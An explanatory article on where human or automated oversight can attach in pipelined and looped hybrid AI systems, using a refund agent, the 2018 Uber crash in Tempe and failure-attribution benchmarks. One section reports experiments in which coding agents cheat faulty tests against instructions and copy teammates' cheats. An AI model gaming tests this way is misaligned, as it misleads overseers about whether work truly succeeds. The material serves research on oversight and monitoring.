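# Where oversight can attach in interleaved and pipelined hybrid AI systems

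## What are pipelined and interleaved systems, and what does oversight need from them?

A hybrid AI system combines at least two of three kinds of component: learned networks, symbolic rules or programs, and search. Examples include most self-driving cars, many game-playing programs and theorem provers, and customer-service assistants that let a language model use software tools. Builders can join the components in two ways. In a pipelined system, the components run in a fixed sequence, and each finishes its work before passing the result to the next. In an interleaved system, they run in a loop and exchange partial results many times before the system acts or answers. The choice affects speed and accuracy. It also affects oversight (watching a system and stepping in when something goes wrong), because an obvious place to look is the interface between components, meaning whatever passes from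 one to another.

### The components

A learned component gets its behaviour from examples. Training an email filter, for instance, adjusts a large set of numerical weights until the filter's output matches the labels that people gave to past messages, and nobody writes down what spam looks like. Saker, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, say that neural networks differ from symbolic systems mainly in how they store information. A symbolic system stores it in explicit terms that a person can in principle follow, such as the rule that every square is a rectangle. A network spreads it over many weights and activations, where an observer would not readily recognise it.

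A symbolic component applies rules, or runs a program, that somebody wrote. McGarry, Wermter and MacIntyre (1999), in *Hybrid Neural Systems*, give the example of a machine alarm that goes off if the temperature is above 60 and rising, or above 70. Anyone can read this rule and change the 70 to 75. But the rule is brittle, because a machine at 65 degrees and cooling needs another rule, as does each new unforeseen case. The word "symbolic" is now used more broadly. Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026), in *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, apply it to any computer program, including one that a language model calls as a tool, such as a calculator or a database query.

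A search component tries out alternatives and compares them. A route planner, for example, extends candidate routes road by road, tracks the length of each, and returns the shortest one that reaches the destination. The number of alternatives grows quickly, so most search programs rely on a heuristic, a rule of thumb for which options to try first. In many hybrids, a trained network supplies the heuristic.

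Software engineers often call such combinations compound AI systems. *The shift from models to compound AI systems* (Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues, 2024) defines these as systems that tackle AI tasks "using multiple interacting components", which may be several calls to models, retrievers (programs that fetch documents) or external tools. Many compound systems are also hybrid, but three calls to the same language model make a compound system in which every component is learned. The paper also raises a design question that matters a good deal for oversight, which is whether ordinary code or a model holds the control logic, meaning the choice of what runs next. In a pipeline, code holds it. In a loop, either can. A chess engine follows a loop that a programmer wrote, whereas a language model with tools picks each next step itself.

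Building a system from several components creates gaps between them that one big model doesn't have. Gravara, Stanisic and Nastic (2026), in *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems*, argue that a single-model system has no point at which it could observe intermediate results and act on them. They are mostly interested in cost and speed, for instance in sending easy questions to a cheap model, but a safety check can go in the same gap as a routing decision. For much the same reason, Zaharia and colleagues think it important to track all of an application's steps and intermediate outputs. The stored record of a run is called its trace.

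### Sequences and loops

The vibration analyser that McGarry and colleagues describe is a simple pipeline for finding bearing faults in large motors and fans. A preprocessing module reduces the raw vibration data to a few important parameters, a neural network detects faults from those parameters, and a rule-based module interprets the network's output and produces a diagnosis. Each module must finish before the next can start, and no data returns to an earlier module. An engineer who doubts a diagnosis can check the parameters and the network's output separately to work out which module went wrong.

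Wermter and Sun (2000), in *Hybrid Neural Systems*, cite a sentence parser called CDP as an example of the opposite arrangement. A network chooses the next parsing action, a symbolic module carries it out, and control returns to the network for the next choice. The network produces a partial answer at each step, so no single handover contains its whole answer, and an engineer who wants to know where a parse went wrong has to go through the partial answers in order.

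The best-known classification in the field comes from a 2020 lecture by the computer scientist Henry Kautz. Saker and colleagues record five types from that lecture, while *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti, 2026) restates the list with six. Kautz sorted systems by which part contains, feeds or shapes which. He did not sort them by timing, so the right-hand column below is an interpretation and not part of his original scheme.

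| Kautz's type | What the parts do | At run time |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Symbolic Neuro Symbolic | Symbols such as words go in and come out; a network does all the work between | A sequence, with one real component |
| 2. Symbolic[Neuro] | A symbolic problem solver calls a network as a subroutine, as in the Go program AlphaGo | Usually a loop |
| 3. Neuro → Symbolic | A network turns raw input into symbols, and a reasoner works on the symbols | A sequence |
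| 4. Neuro: Symbolic → Neuro | Symbolic rules determine how a network trains | Neither; only the network runs |
| 5. Neuro_Symbolic | Rules enter the network's weights and its loss function, the score that training tries to lower | Neither; only the network runs |
| 6. Neuro[Symbolic] | A neural engine calls on symbolic reasoning inside its own processing | A loop |

A system's type does not always determine when its parts run. *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (2026), a study of online hate speech, shows Symbolic[Neuro] with little looping. It divides the work of such systems into three steps: somebody specifies a logical scaffold, language models evaluate the natural-language input, and symbolic computation does the rest. Scaraggi and colleagues describe the two parts of type 3 as parallel, while Saker and colleagues describe a cascade from the network into the reasoner.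 "Cascade" is more accurate, because the reasoner has nothing to work on until the network has delivered some symbols.

Type 6, Neuro[Symbolic], was an aspiration when Kautz proposed it. Saker and colleagues sorted 43 papers from leading conferences up to 2020 and found 13 cascades, 9 cases of Symbolic[Neuro] and none of Neuro[Symbolic]. Scaraggi and colleagues still present it as a theoretical ideal, which may now be too strict. A language model that interrupts its own text to call a theorem prover, then continues with the result, comes fairly close. The University of Virginia's *Neurosymbolic Reasoning* page lists a 2025 paper by Kautz, "Tools Are All You Need", under the heading of giving language models formal reasoning tools.

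### Three matters inside "tight coupling"

In the 1990s, Larry Medsker sorted hybrid systems by how closely their parts are connected, calling them loosely coupled, tightly coupled or fully integrated. According to McGarry and colleagues, his categories depended on how modules communicate, with loosely coupled modules exchanging files and more closely connected ones sharing memory. Wermter and Sun kept the three labels but put more weight on the order in which modules run. In their loosely coupled systems, one module has to finish before the next begins, and communication runs one way. Tightly coupled modules share data structures, pass knowledge in both directions, and can influence each other before either has finished. In a fully integrated system, an outside observer cannot tell the modules apart.

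Later sources still use these terms inconsistently. IEEE's overview page *Hybrid intelligent systems* describes loose coupling as calling modules in sequence and tight coupling as fusing them, so the loose end of the scale concerns timing and the tight end concerns what the parts are made of. *Hybridization Beyond Modularity* (Schmid, 2026) compares Medsker's division with one by Sebastian Bader and Pascal Hitzler, but the two divide the field differently. *Dimensions of Neural-symbolic Integration* (Bader and Hitzler, 2005) separates hybrid systems, where neural and symbolic parts work side by side, from integrated ones, where a single network does the symbolic processing itself. The survey covers only integrated systems and has no scale from loose to tight.

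An early example shows the problem with a single scale. McGarry and colleagues class their vibration analyser as passively coupled, the loosest grade in their scheme. That label fits the order in which the modules run, which is strictly one after another. But the modules communicate by function calls, a channel the scheme assigns to interleaved systems, the closest grade.

Coupling in timing and coupling in form are better considered separately. Coupling in timing is how often the components exchange information, such as once per task or at every step. Coupling in form is what kind of content they exchange. Chiatti and colleagues place these kinds of content on a spectrum. At one end are latent representations, the vectors of numbers inside a network, which capture statistical structure well but offer little to inspect or adjust. Next come graphs, causal models and natural language, then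 program code and structured data formats, and finally formal languages with unambiguous meaning. A latent interface is made of vectors to which no person has assigned a meaning. A typed interface has declared fields, ranges and meanings that a program can check.

Coupling in training refers to whether learning signals cross the interface between components. Under joint training, two components learn together from the final result, and errors in one lead to adjustments in the other. This is routine inside a single neural network. The usual method requires every part to be differentiable (roughly, to respond smoothly to small changes), which search engines and code interpreters are not, but Zaharia and colleagues describe workarounds.

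An example from automated reasoning shows how far timing, form and training can diverge. *Current Practices for Building LLM-Powered Reasoning Tools Are Ad Hoc* (Bembenek, 2025) criticises what it calls the sequential architecture, in which language model calls and symbolic algorithms stay strictly apart and any piece of data is at any moment either neural or symbolic. One of its main examples is the guess-and-check loop, in which a language model proposes a solution, a symbolic verifier tests it, and the model tries again with the verifier's feedback if the test fails. The word "sequential" is misleading about the timing, because the loop has no upper limit on the number of rounds. It does fit the form, since the two sides are cleanly separate and an engineer can read every candidate solution and every error report. The two sides don't need any connection in training, because an off-the-shelf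 model will do.

Conversely, an application can be a plain sequence of modules, with readable text at every handover, and still have its modules adjusted to one another. DSPy, a programming framework that Zaharia and colleagues present, can produce such an application. It takes an application built from language model calls and other tools and tunes each module's instructions, examples and sometimes weights to raise a score on the final output.

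Wermter and Sun warn that tight coupling makes communication faster and more active "but also more difficult to control". In McGarry and colleagues' account, modules that share memory take more effort to synchronise, which is a problem for programmers rather than a verdict on safety. Bembenek even argues that a closer union can give stronger guarantees. In the proposed design, a symbolic algorithm runs as written, and a language model keeps up a running "intuition" that only influences which of the permitted steps comes next. If the symbolic algorithm always stops within a certain number of steps, so does the combination, whereas a guess-and-check loop around a model that keeps hallucinating may never finish. This is a position paper with one small proof-of-concept test, so it offers more argument than evidence. Still, it is a good reason to ask which kind of coupling is meant before concluding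 that a tightly coupled system is hard to oversee.

### One refund assistant, wired twice

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* names refund approval in customer service as a suitable job for an agent, a language model that manages a workflow and chooses its own tools. Refunds make a convenient test case because the stakes are obvious and a payment is hard to take back. Suppose a shop lets its assistant refund up to 500 dollars without approval and sends larger requests to a member of staff. A customer writes that a coffee machine arrived with a cracked tank, gives the order number, and asks for the 340 dollars back.

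Wired as a pipeline, the assistant works in four steps:

1. Read the request. A program receives the message and files it under the customer's account.
2. Extract the facts. A language model fills in a fixed form with the order number, the amount, the purchase date and whether the customer reports damage.
3. Apply the rules. Ordinary code checks that the order exists, that the purchase is recent enough and that the amount is no more than 500 dollars. The result is approval, refusal or referral to staff.
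4. Pay. A payment program sends the approved amount.

An overseer can read the message, the completed form, the list of rules that passed or failed, and the payment order, and can halt the run at each handover. If the model has misread the amount, a staff member can correct the form, and the rules then use the corrected figure. Changing one line lowers the limit to 300 dollars for the whole shop. However, the overseer cannot read how the language model got from the message to the form. The form can also omit relevant facts. If the customer mentions having bought the machine second-hand from a neighbour, and the form has no field for that, the rules cannot be applied to that fact.

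In the loop version, a language model receives the message, the shop's written policy and tools for looking up orders, writing to the customer and issuing refunds. It calls one tool, reads the result and picks the next, until it reaches an exit condition. OpenAI describes this kind of while loop as central to how an agent functions. In one run, the model might look up the order, find two machines on it, ask the customer which one broke, and then issue the refund. In the next, it might take fifteen steps in a different sequence.

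Here the overseer can read every tool call with its arguments, every result, every message to the customer, and whatever reasoning the model writes out. This trace is longer than the pipeline's and in some respects richer, since the question about the two machines has no counterpart in the pipeline. The overseer can also block actions by placing a small program between the model and its tools that refuses any refund call above 500 dollars, or holds it until a person approves. A limit that appears only in the written policy works only if the model follows the policy, but if the refund tool's own code enforces the limit, a call for 600 dollars fails whatever the model decides.

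In the loop, no form or other single record holds the facts on which the decision rests. The facts are spread across the conversation, and the network weighs them internally. An overseer who corrects a figure in one tool result can't be sure that the next choice will use the corrected figure.

### Monitoring, intervention and five conditions

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) bases its account of human oversight on monitoring and intervention. Monitoring means reading a system's states or outputs to detect problems. Intervention means changing, blocking or replacing a state or output so that later behaviour changes, and the paper's examples range from correcting one output to redesigning the whole system. Intervention requires more than monitoring because the overseer needs enough understanding to recognise when a change is needed and enough causal influence to make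 it. People who are given responsibility without that influence provide only an illusion of control.

An attachment point is a place in a running system where an overseer (a person or a program) can read, check or change what passes through. Its usefulness depends on five conditions.

The content has to be readable, so that the overseer can tell what it stands for. Readability depends mainly on the content's form, and also on who is reading. A program can compare 340 with 500 many thousands of times an hour, but a paragraph on why the damage seems genuine needs a person or another model to read it.

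An intermediate output that an overseer checks has to be causal, in the sense that later steps depend on it. In the refund pipeline, the payment program takes its figure from the approved form, so changing the form changes the payment. In the loop, the model might write, just before paying, that the damage looks genuine. That sentence may be the reason for the refund, or a by-product of a choice the network had already made. One way to find out is to replace the sentence with its opposite, resume the run from there, and see whether the refund is still paid. If it is, the sentence is of little use to an overseer, however clear it is.

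Completeness means that nothing relevant bypasses the oversight point. Suppose a loop issues two refunds of 450 dollars on a 900-dollar order. A check on each call reads the correct amount and can block the payment, but it lets both refunds through. Adding up the refunds per order closes this gap, but it reopens if someone gives the model another tool that issues store credit. Pipelines have the same weakness wherever data can bypass the checked interface. If the payment program copied the bank account number straight from the customer's message, a fraudulent number would reach it without passing through the form or the rules.

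The oversight point must also come before the irreversible act. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which halts or overrides single outputs before harm occurs, from systemic oversight, which recalibrates or redesigns the system to prevent future harm. A monthly audit of refunds is systemic. It may well lead the shop to lower its limit, but it does not recover any money. Even automatic checks can come too late. OpenAI notes that its software kit by default runs guardrails, the automatic checks on an agent, at the same time as the agent, and raises an exception when one fails. This saves waiting at little risk for a chat answer, but a check that takes two seconds cannot stop a refund that is paid in one. OpenAI's guide also recommends rating each tool by risk, pausing before high-risk functions, and involving a person when the agent is about to authorise a large refund.

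Finally, the point has to be stable, keeping its meaning through further training. Scaraggi and colleagues describe a proposal by Subbarao Kambhampati and others for a vocabulary of symbols that people and AI systems share, continually refined through human feedback to keep it consistent over time. The need for such refinement suggests that the symbols' meanings could otherwise drift. In the refund pipeline, the danger would come from joint training. If the shop retrained its extraction model on final outcomes and rewarded it whenever a case closed without a complaint, the model could learn to mark "damage reported" for customers who are likely to make a fuss, whether or not anything broke. The form would look the same, and every rule that relies on the field would still pass. Training the model only on forms that staff have filled in by hand would keep the field's meaning tied to its name,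 but the model would lose whatever it could have learned from outcomes.

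## What can an overseer see and change in a pipeline?

Software engineers have used the gaps between the stages of a pipeline for about fifty years. In *Interpretable Context Methodology*, Van Clief and McDermott (2026) trace the practice to Unix, where small programs passed plain text to one another, and to the later pipe-and-filter pattern, in which an engineer can inspect, test or replace any component on its own. An overseer of a hybrid AI system can use such a gap to record the data passing through, test it against rules, replace a value, or swap the component behind the gap. After a failure, the record may also show which stage caused it.

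### Recording, testing, replacing and swapping

Recording takes the least effort of these, and the others depend on it. A useful record includes each component's input as well as its output, because an output that looks absurd may be a reasonable response to a bad input.

A value can pass rule-based tests and still be wrong. In the refund pipeline, a program can reject a form whose amount is negative or whose purchase date is in the future. With access to the order database, it can also reject an amount larger than the order total. But if the customer asked for 240 dollars on a 400-dollar order and the language model wrote 340, the form passes all of these tests. Only a comparison with the customer's message would expose the error.

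An overseer can repair a run without restarting it by replacing a value. Van Clief and McDermott organise a language model's work into numbered folders, one for each stage. Each stage saves its result as a text file, which a person can edit before the next stage runs. The next stage then works from the edited version. This needs no programming, so a subject expert can make the correction. It suits work that somebody already reviews at each step. Van Clief and McDermott concede that conventional agent frameworks are better for branching, parallel tasks and automatic recovery from errors.

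Replacing a component changes every later run, whereas editing a value repairs only one. In ordinary software, a replacement is fairly safe if it keeps the old interface, but this is less assured with learned components. Schuler, Scotti and Mirandola (2026), in *Beyond Monolithic Models*, cite a maxim from research on maintaining machine-learning systems: "changing anything changes everything". Retraining an upstream component shifts the mix of outputs it sends on, and what a later component learned from the old mix may no longer hold. For example, a new extraction model that ticks "damage reported" more readily would fill in the same form in the same format, but the shop would pay more refunds.

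### Symbolic seams

Schuler and colleagues want engineers to specify and maintain the boundary itself, with version numbers, as they would any other part of the system. They call such a boundary a symbolic seam and place it in the connection between two components, not inside either one. Its definition has four parts:

Seam(φ) = ⟨T_in, T_out, C^(v), S_trace⟩

T_in and T_out are the types of object that may enter and leave. C^(v) is a bundle of constraints (policies, domain rules, safety limits) with a version number v. S_trace sets the format of the record. In operation, the seam is a function:

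φ: T_in × C^(v) → T_out × Status × Trace, where Trace = ⟨v, evidence⟩

It takes an incoming object and the constraints in force. It returns an outgoing object, a status, and a trace with the version number and the evidence for the decision.

In the refund pipeline, a seam could sit between the extraction model and the payment program. It would receive the completed form and check it against version 7 of the constraints, which might contain a 500-dollar limit and a 90-day return window. For the coffee machine, the seam would output an approved claim for 340 dollars and a trace with the entries "version 7", "340 is below 500" and "bought 12 days ago". To lower the limit to 300, the shop would issue version 8, run last month's forms through it to see which decisions change, and go back to version 7 if the results looked wrong. A customer who disputes an old refusal could find out which rules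 applied at the time.

Learned components complicate the types. Schuler and colleagues allow a type to include statistical properties beside its fields and ranges, such as a bound on calibration. When a calibrated extraction model reports 90% confidence, it is right about 90% of the time. A single form can't show whether the model meets that bound, so a check at the seam would need many forms with known answers. The first item on the paper's research agenda is how to write contracts for such variable outputs and keep them checkable.

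The definition comes with four design commitments. Components exchange inspectable objects with a declared structure. Engineers can change constraints or roll them back without retraining. The system writes its traces as it runs, so nobody has to infer a rationale afterwards. A change behind a seam has a limited and diagnosable effect elsewhere, unless the interface itself changes. The paper's example is an office assistant that starts workflows under changing approval rules. If the rules are built into a single trained model, a new rule may require retraining and a full round of tests. If they are in prompts, someone edits the prompts but has no contract to test the result against. With seams, engineers issue a new version of the constraint and test at the seam.

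Schuler and colleagues report no experiment to test this proposal. They suggest measuring how far changes spread, how much work it takes to re-establish confidence, and how often contracts break, but they give no such measurements. These would matter most for the fourth commitment, since the maxim about changing anything is a reason to doubt that a retrained component will leave its neighbours unaffected. The seam guarantees only that engineers can check the declared interface, not that the downstream reasoning is complete or that a label keeps its meaning when the component that assigns it learns something new. Schuler and colleagues also grant that training a whole system end to end can give better raw performance, because it exploits the entanglement that seams would remove.

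### The arithmetic of checking

A simple calculation illustrates how much checks at the boundaries between stages could help. Suppose a pipeline has five stages, each right 95% of the time, and the final result is right only if every stage is. The overall success rate is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. If a check after each stage catches and repairs 80% of the errors, each stage's error rate falls from 5% to 1%. The overall success rate then rises to 0.99⁵, or about 95%, and failures per 1,000 runs fall from 226 to 49.

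In theory, a single check at the end that caught and repaired 80% of the 226 failed runs would do equally well, leaving 45. The case for checking at every boundary therefore rests on errors being easier to catch and repair close to where they arise, not on the number of checks. A misread amount is easy to spot on a form next to the customer's message, but very hard to spot in a list of completed payments.

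The 95% figure assumes that every caught error is corrected. If only half are, each stage is right 97% of the time and the whole pipeline 86%.

It also assumes that the checks never raise a false alarm. A thousand runs produce 5,000 stage outputs, of which about 4,750 are correct. A check that wrongly flags 2% of these adds 95 false alarms to the 200 real ones, and someone has to review them all. If the system automatically repairs flagged outputs and spoils the correct ones in the process, each stage is right 97.1% of the time and the whole pipeline is again right about 86% of the time. Once the false-alarm rate reaches roughly 4%, the checks spoil as many outputs as they fix.

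Independence is the least realistic assumption. If the same difficult cases cause errors at every stage, the errors are concentrated in fewer runs, and the success rate without checks is higher than 77%. Correlation does harm when a check tends to miss the errors its own stage makes. A language model that misunderstands a customer's message may misunderstand it in the same way when it acts as the checker. Suppose each check still catches 80% of half the errors, but only 20% of the other half because it shares the stage's weakness. It then catches 50% overall, and the pipeline is right about 88% of the time. Checks that compare an output only with the one just before it also pass a correct calculation based on a wrong figure.

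### Five seconds in Tempe

The fear of false alarms shaped the braking design of a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. On the evening of 18 March, the car, a Volvo SUV that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash, and its *Vehicle Automation Report* describes the car's processing step by step.

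The software ran its stages in a fixed order and repeated them as new sensor data came in. Perception detected and tracked an object and labeled it a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". Prediction assigned the object a goal based on its label, and used that goal and the object's earlier positions (its tracking history) to generate possible paths. Motion planning then adjusted the car's course and speed.

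Two rules in the prediction stage mattered. First, the software stopped using an object's tracking history whenever the object's label changed. Second, objects labeled "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as standing still and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's way. The radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the log records what followed.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
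|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (by radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (by lidar, a laser scanner) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
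| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the software gave the woman a new label, it treated her as stationary. When a label lasted long enough to build up some history, the software predicted that she would travel along the road with the traffic. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

The car planned to steer around the woman 1.5 seconds before impact, but by 1.2 seconds before impact that was no longer possible. Uber's software defined an emergency as one that needed braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a change in braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, it delayed its planned braking for one second while it verified the hazard or the human operator took over. Uber told investigators it added the delay because false alarms might otherwise cause needless violent manoeuvres.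 According to the NTSB, the car did not alert the operator when the delay began. When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, full braking could no longer prevent the collision, and the system was designed not to brake fully just to make a collision less severe. The car sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, but it hit her at 39 miles per hour.

The operator was supposed to be the check on the driving system, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* lists her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators as contributing factors. An attentive operator would probably have had time to react. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's emergency braking in autonomous mode, partly because the two systems'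 radars used the same frequencies and partly because the brake module had no rule for prioritizing their commands.

The interfaces between the stages let investigators establish that the sensors had worked, that the labels had kept changing, and that the prediction stage had dropped the history each time they changed. Uber later ran the logged sensor data through its September 2018 software. Uber reported that the new version identified a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, predicted her path across the road, and began braking with more than 4 seconds left. Because the new version also contained other changes, the result does not isolate the effect of any one repair.

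The same information did not prevent the crash while the car was driving. A small program at the boundary between perception and prediction could have counted how often the label changed and slowed the car for an object the system could not identify. The NTSB's description of the system includes no such check. After the crash, Uber changed the system to keep an object's tracking history when its label changed, removed the one-second delay, allowed emergency braking to reduce the force of a collision, and left the Volvo's own braking system on. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but its tests were at speeds of up to 25 miles per hour, and the car in Tempe had been travelling at 45.

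### Finding the step that failed

The NTSB had more than a year to explain one crash, but companies that run language-model agents may have thousands of failed runs to explain. Researchers have therefore tried to automate the work, which they call failure attribution. They usually look for the decisive error, which *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) defines as the earliest wrong step whose correction would have made the run succeed. Many of the test systems are not strict pipelines, because their agents take turns in an order that can vary, but their records have a similar form, a numbered list of which agent produced what.

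The first benchmark for the task, Who&When, appeared in 2025 and contains 184 failed runs, each annotated with the responsible agent and the decisive step. Who&When tested three procedures with a language model as the judge: reading the whole record at once, reading it step by step, and repeatedly halving it to find the decisive step. When Deng and colleagues repeated these procedures with 2026 models, the judges often named the right agent but seldom the right step.

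Their own method first identifies which steps used material from which earlier ones. It then marks suspicious steps, traces each one back to its sources and forward to its effects, and has a model choose among the candidates. In one run, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12, a second agent compared two rankings at step 16, and step 19 reported five shared films instead of the correct six. The table contained the missing film, *Demon Slayer*, but the second agent had overlooked it. The method attributed the error to step 16, as the human annotation did.

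*AgenTracer* trains a small model on failures with known causes. The researchers planted the fault in some of these failures and identified it in others by replaying them with a step changed. On Who&When, the small model beats much larger general-purpose models by up to 18%.

The content of the record matters about as much as the attribution method. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that Who&When stores each agent's output but not its input, and estimates that developers could not reliably assign blame in at least 21% of its cases. The paper introduces TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs with complete inputs, tool logs and system descriptions, and tests the same attribution methods with and without this extra material. A third benchmark, *Who&When Pro*, has 12,326 failures. Each was made by replaying the first part of a successful run exactly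 and then planting an error, so the step to blame is known.

| Failed runs | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, 184 runs | A model reads the whole record | 62.5% | 17.9% |
| Who&When, 184 runs | Deng and colleagues | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| TraceElephant, outputs only | An agent searches the record | 54% | 17% |
| TraceElephant, full record | An agent searches the record | 66% | 30% |
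| *Who&When Pro*, 300 selected runs | Deng and colleagues | 85.4% | 80.3% |

The two TraceElephant rows are the most useful for a designer because they differ only in the record. Leaving the inputs and the system description out of the record cuts accuracy in identifying the faulty step almost in half. With the full record, letting the method re-run the system from a suspect step, to test whether a change there alters the outcome, raises accuracy slightly, to 33%.

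The 80% in the last row needs more caution, because planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word-based classifier that processes each step of a *Who&When Pro* run in isolation, so it cannot detect that a step contradicts an earlier one. For one of the agent systems in the benchmark, it still found the planted error in all 311 runs, while GPT-4.1, given the whole run, found 58.8%. The planting had left traces in the wording, and in nearly every run the agent's written reasoning also stopped right after the error. Judges fine-tuned on these runs scored almost 100%, but lost between 31 and 99 points when Xu and Gao added further reasoning after the error. General-purpose judges lost at most 9 points. Deng and colleagues use general-purpose models, so their result is probably not just an artefact of the planting.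 However, on a benchmark with both planted and natural errors, Xu and Gao's word-based classifier found 66% of the planted errors and 20% of the natural ones, although the two groups also differ in subject matter.

It is also unclear whether a single right answer exists. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three people annotated each failed run. Their agreement on the critical step, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.91 for runs that averaged 29 steps and 0.67 for coding runs that averaged 120. Definitions of the decisive error also differ. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a second agent, assigned to verify facts, lets it through. Under Deng and colleagues' definition, the invention is the decisive error, but Chen and colleagues blame the verifier because the run was still recoverable until the verifier failed. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) has models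 name the steps that contributed, instead of a single decisive one, and give a reason and a better action for each.

Coarser questions get more reliable answers. *Verifying the Verifiers* presents AutoTriage, a system that decides whether a failed coding run was the agent's fault or came from a defect in the task. When it could execute code, it reached an agreement score of 0.83, compared with 0.93 among human annotators. An overseer deciding which component to repair may need only this kind of answer, or the name of the responsible agent. Correcting a value halfway through a run requires knowing the exact step, which even the best method in the table gets wrong on nearly half of the natural failures.

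### Rejected outputs that other components can still read

An overseer who finds a bad output in time can block it from becoming the next component's input, but the output may remain visible elsewhere. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on what happens then. Coding agents received programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told agents to abort and explain if a task was impossible. When agents worked alone, only 7% cheated by passing the faulty test anyway. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, and 94% of those who saw a cheat there labelled "accepted" cheated as well.

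One experiment placed an AI reviewer at the boundary. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the next agent still saw the cheat in the record, nearly always labeled "rejected", and 59 of the 172 agents cheated. In another experiment, the record included a note that an audit had reversed an earlier acceptance and that the cheating agent had been penalized. 68% of agents still copied the cheat, compared with 96% when the acceptance stood.

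Vaid offers two explanations. An "accepted" label may act as permission, and the cheat itself provides a method, since it is working code that passes a test every honest solution fails. Rejecting the cheat removes the permission, but the next agent can still see the method. The arithmetic above assumes that errors are independent, but here one agent's error makes the next agent's more likely, even when the check between them has worked.

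Warnings from honest agents helped more, provided they came early. When an unlabelled record contained one cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning in the team chat reduced that to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But once the cheat had already been labelled as accepted in the record, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. The choice of model also made a large difference. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

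These agents were teammates who shared a record, but a stricter pipeline could hide rejected work from its components. Vaid names removing such work from the record as a remedy for future research to test. One experiment gives some reason to expect this to help. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem with an empty record. When they continued in the same conversation, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had never seen a cheat. When fresh agents took over with only the first agents' written notes, 39% cheated. Passing on only the notes seems to have prevented most of the spread. The overseer's log should contain everything, so this is a reason for designers to keep it separate from the record that the components read.

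### What no later check can recover

Narrow handovers can discard information that a later stage needs. Let X be the original input, Y the value that crosses the boundary, and Z anything that later stages compute from Y alone. The data-processing inequality from information theory then gives I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y), where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. This limit applies to every validator, rule and model after the boundary, however capable, unless that component can consult X by some other route.

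In Tempe, 2.6 seconds before impact, the prediction stage was working with a new label, "bicycle", and a current position. Both would have passed a format check. But a parked bicycle and a woman walking a bicycle into the car's path can have the same label and position at a given instant, and only the earlier positions tell them apart. Those positions were still in the log, so investigators could recover them afterwards, but the prediction stage no longer used them, and the motion planner received a stationary object. Likewise, Deng and colleagues' method could find the overlooked film only because the record contained the whole table. Nobody could have told from the count of five alone that a film was missing, or which one it was.

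Sending the source along with the summary would give later stages the details that the summary omits. In the refund pipeline, the form has no field for a second-hand purchase, but later stages could still find that detail in the customer's message if the pipeline sent it with the form. The rules can't use the message until another component interprets it, however, and if that component is also a language model, its output needs to be checked too.

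## How do cognitive architectures stay readable while their parts run in lockstep?

Cognitive architectures avoid the information loss of a narrow handover by giving every component access to the same memory at every step. Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, describes a cognitive architecture as task-independent infrastructure that learns, stores and applies an agent's knowledge to produce behaviour. In practice, it is a fixed control cycle running over a shared working memory. Programmers supply the knowledge for a particular task, mostly as if-then rules. The two oldest and most widely used are Soar, which dates from the early 1980s and is used mainly to build AI agents, and ACT-R, which is used mainly to model human thinking.

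The components of ACT-R and Soar are tightly coupled in timing. When the architectures model human behaviour, selecting and applying one action represents about 50 milliseconds, according to Laird's *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022). A minute of behaviour can therefore contain about 1,200 decisions. But the components exchange symbols, which a person or a program can read after each decision.

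### One cycle in Soar

Soar's working memory is a set of triples, each made of an object, an attribute and a value. The standard example in the Soar manual has three blocks, A, B and C, on a table, and the goal is to stack A on B and B on C. Triples record that an object is a block, is named A and is on top of the table.

Each cycle begins with input from the senses and from long-term memory. Then all the rules that match working memory fire in parallel. Some draw inferences, for example that a block with nothing on top of it is clear. Others propose operators, Soar's term for possible actions, and the opening position has six. Still others compare the proposals and add preferences, such as "better than" or "reject". These inferences, proposals and preferences last only while the conditions that produced them hold. If somebody puts a block on A, the inference that A is clear disappears, and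 so does every proposal that relied on it.

When no more rules fire, a fixed procedure reads the preferences and selects one operator. The rules for that operator then change working memory or write a motor command, and the output phase sends the command.

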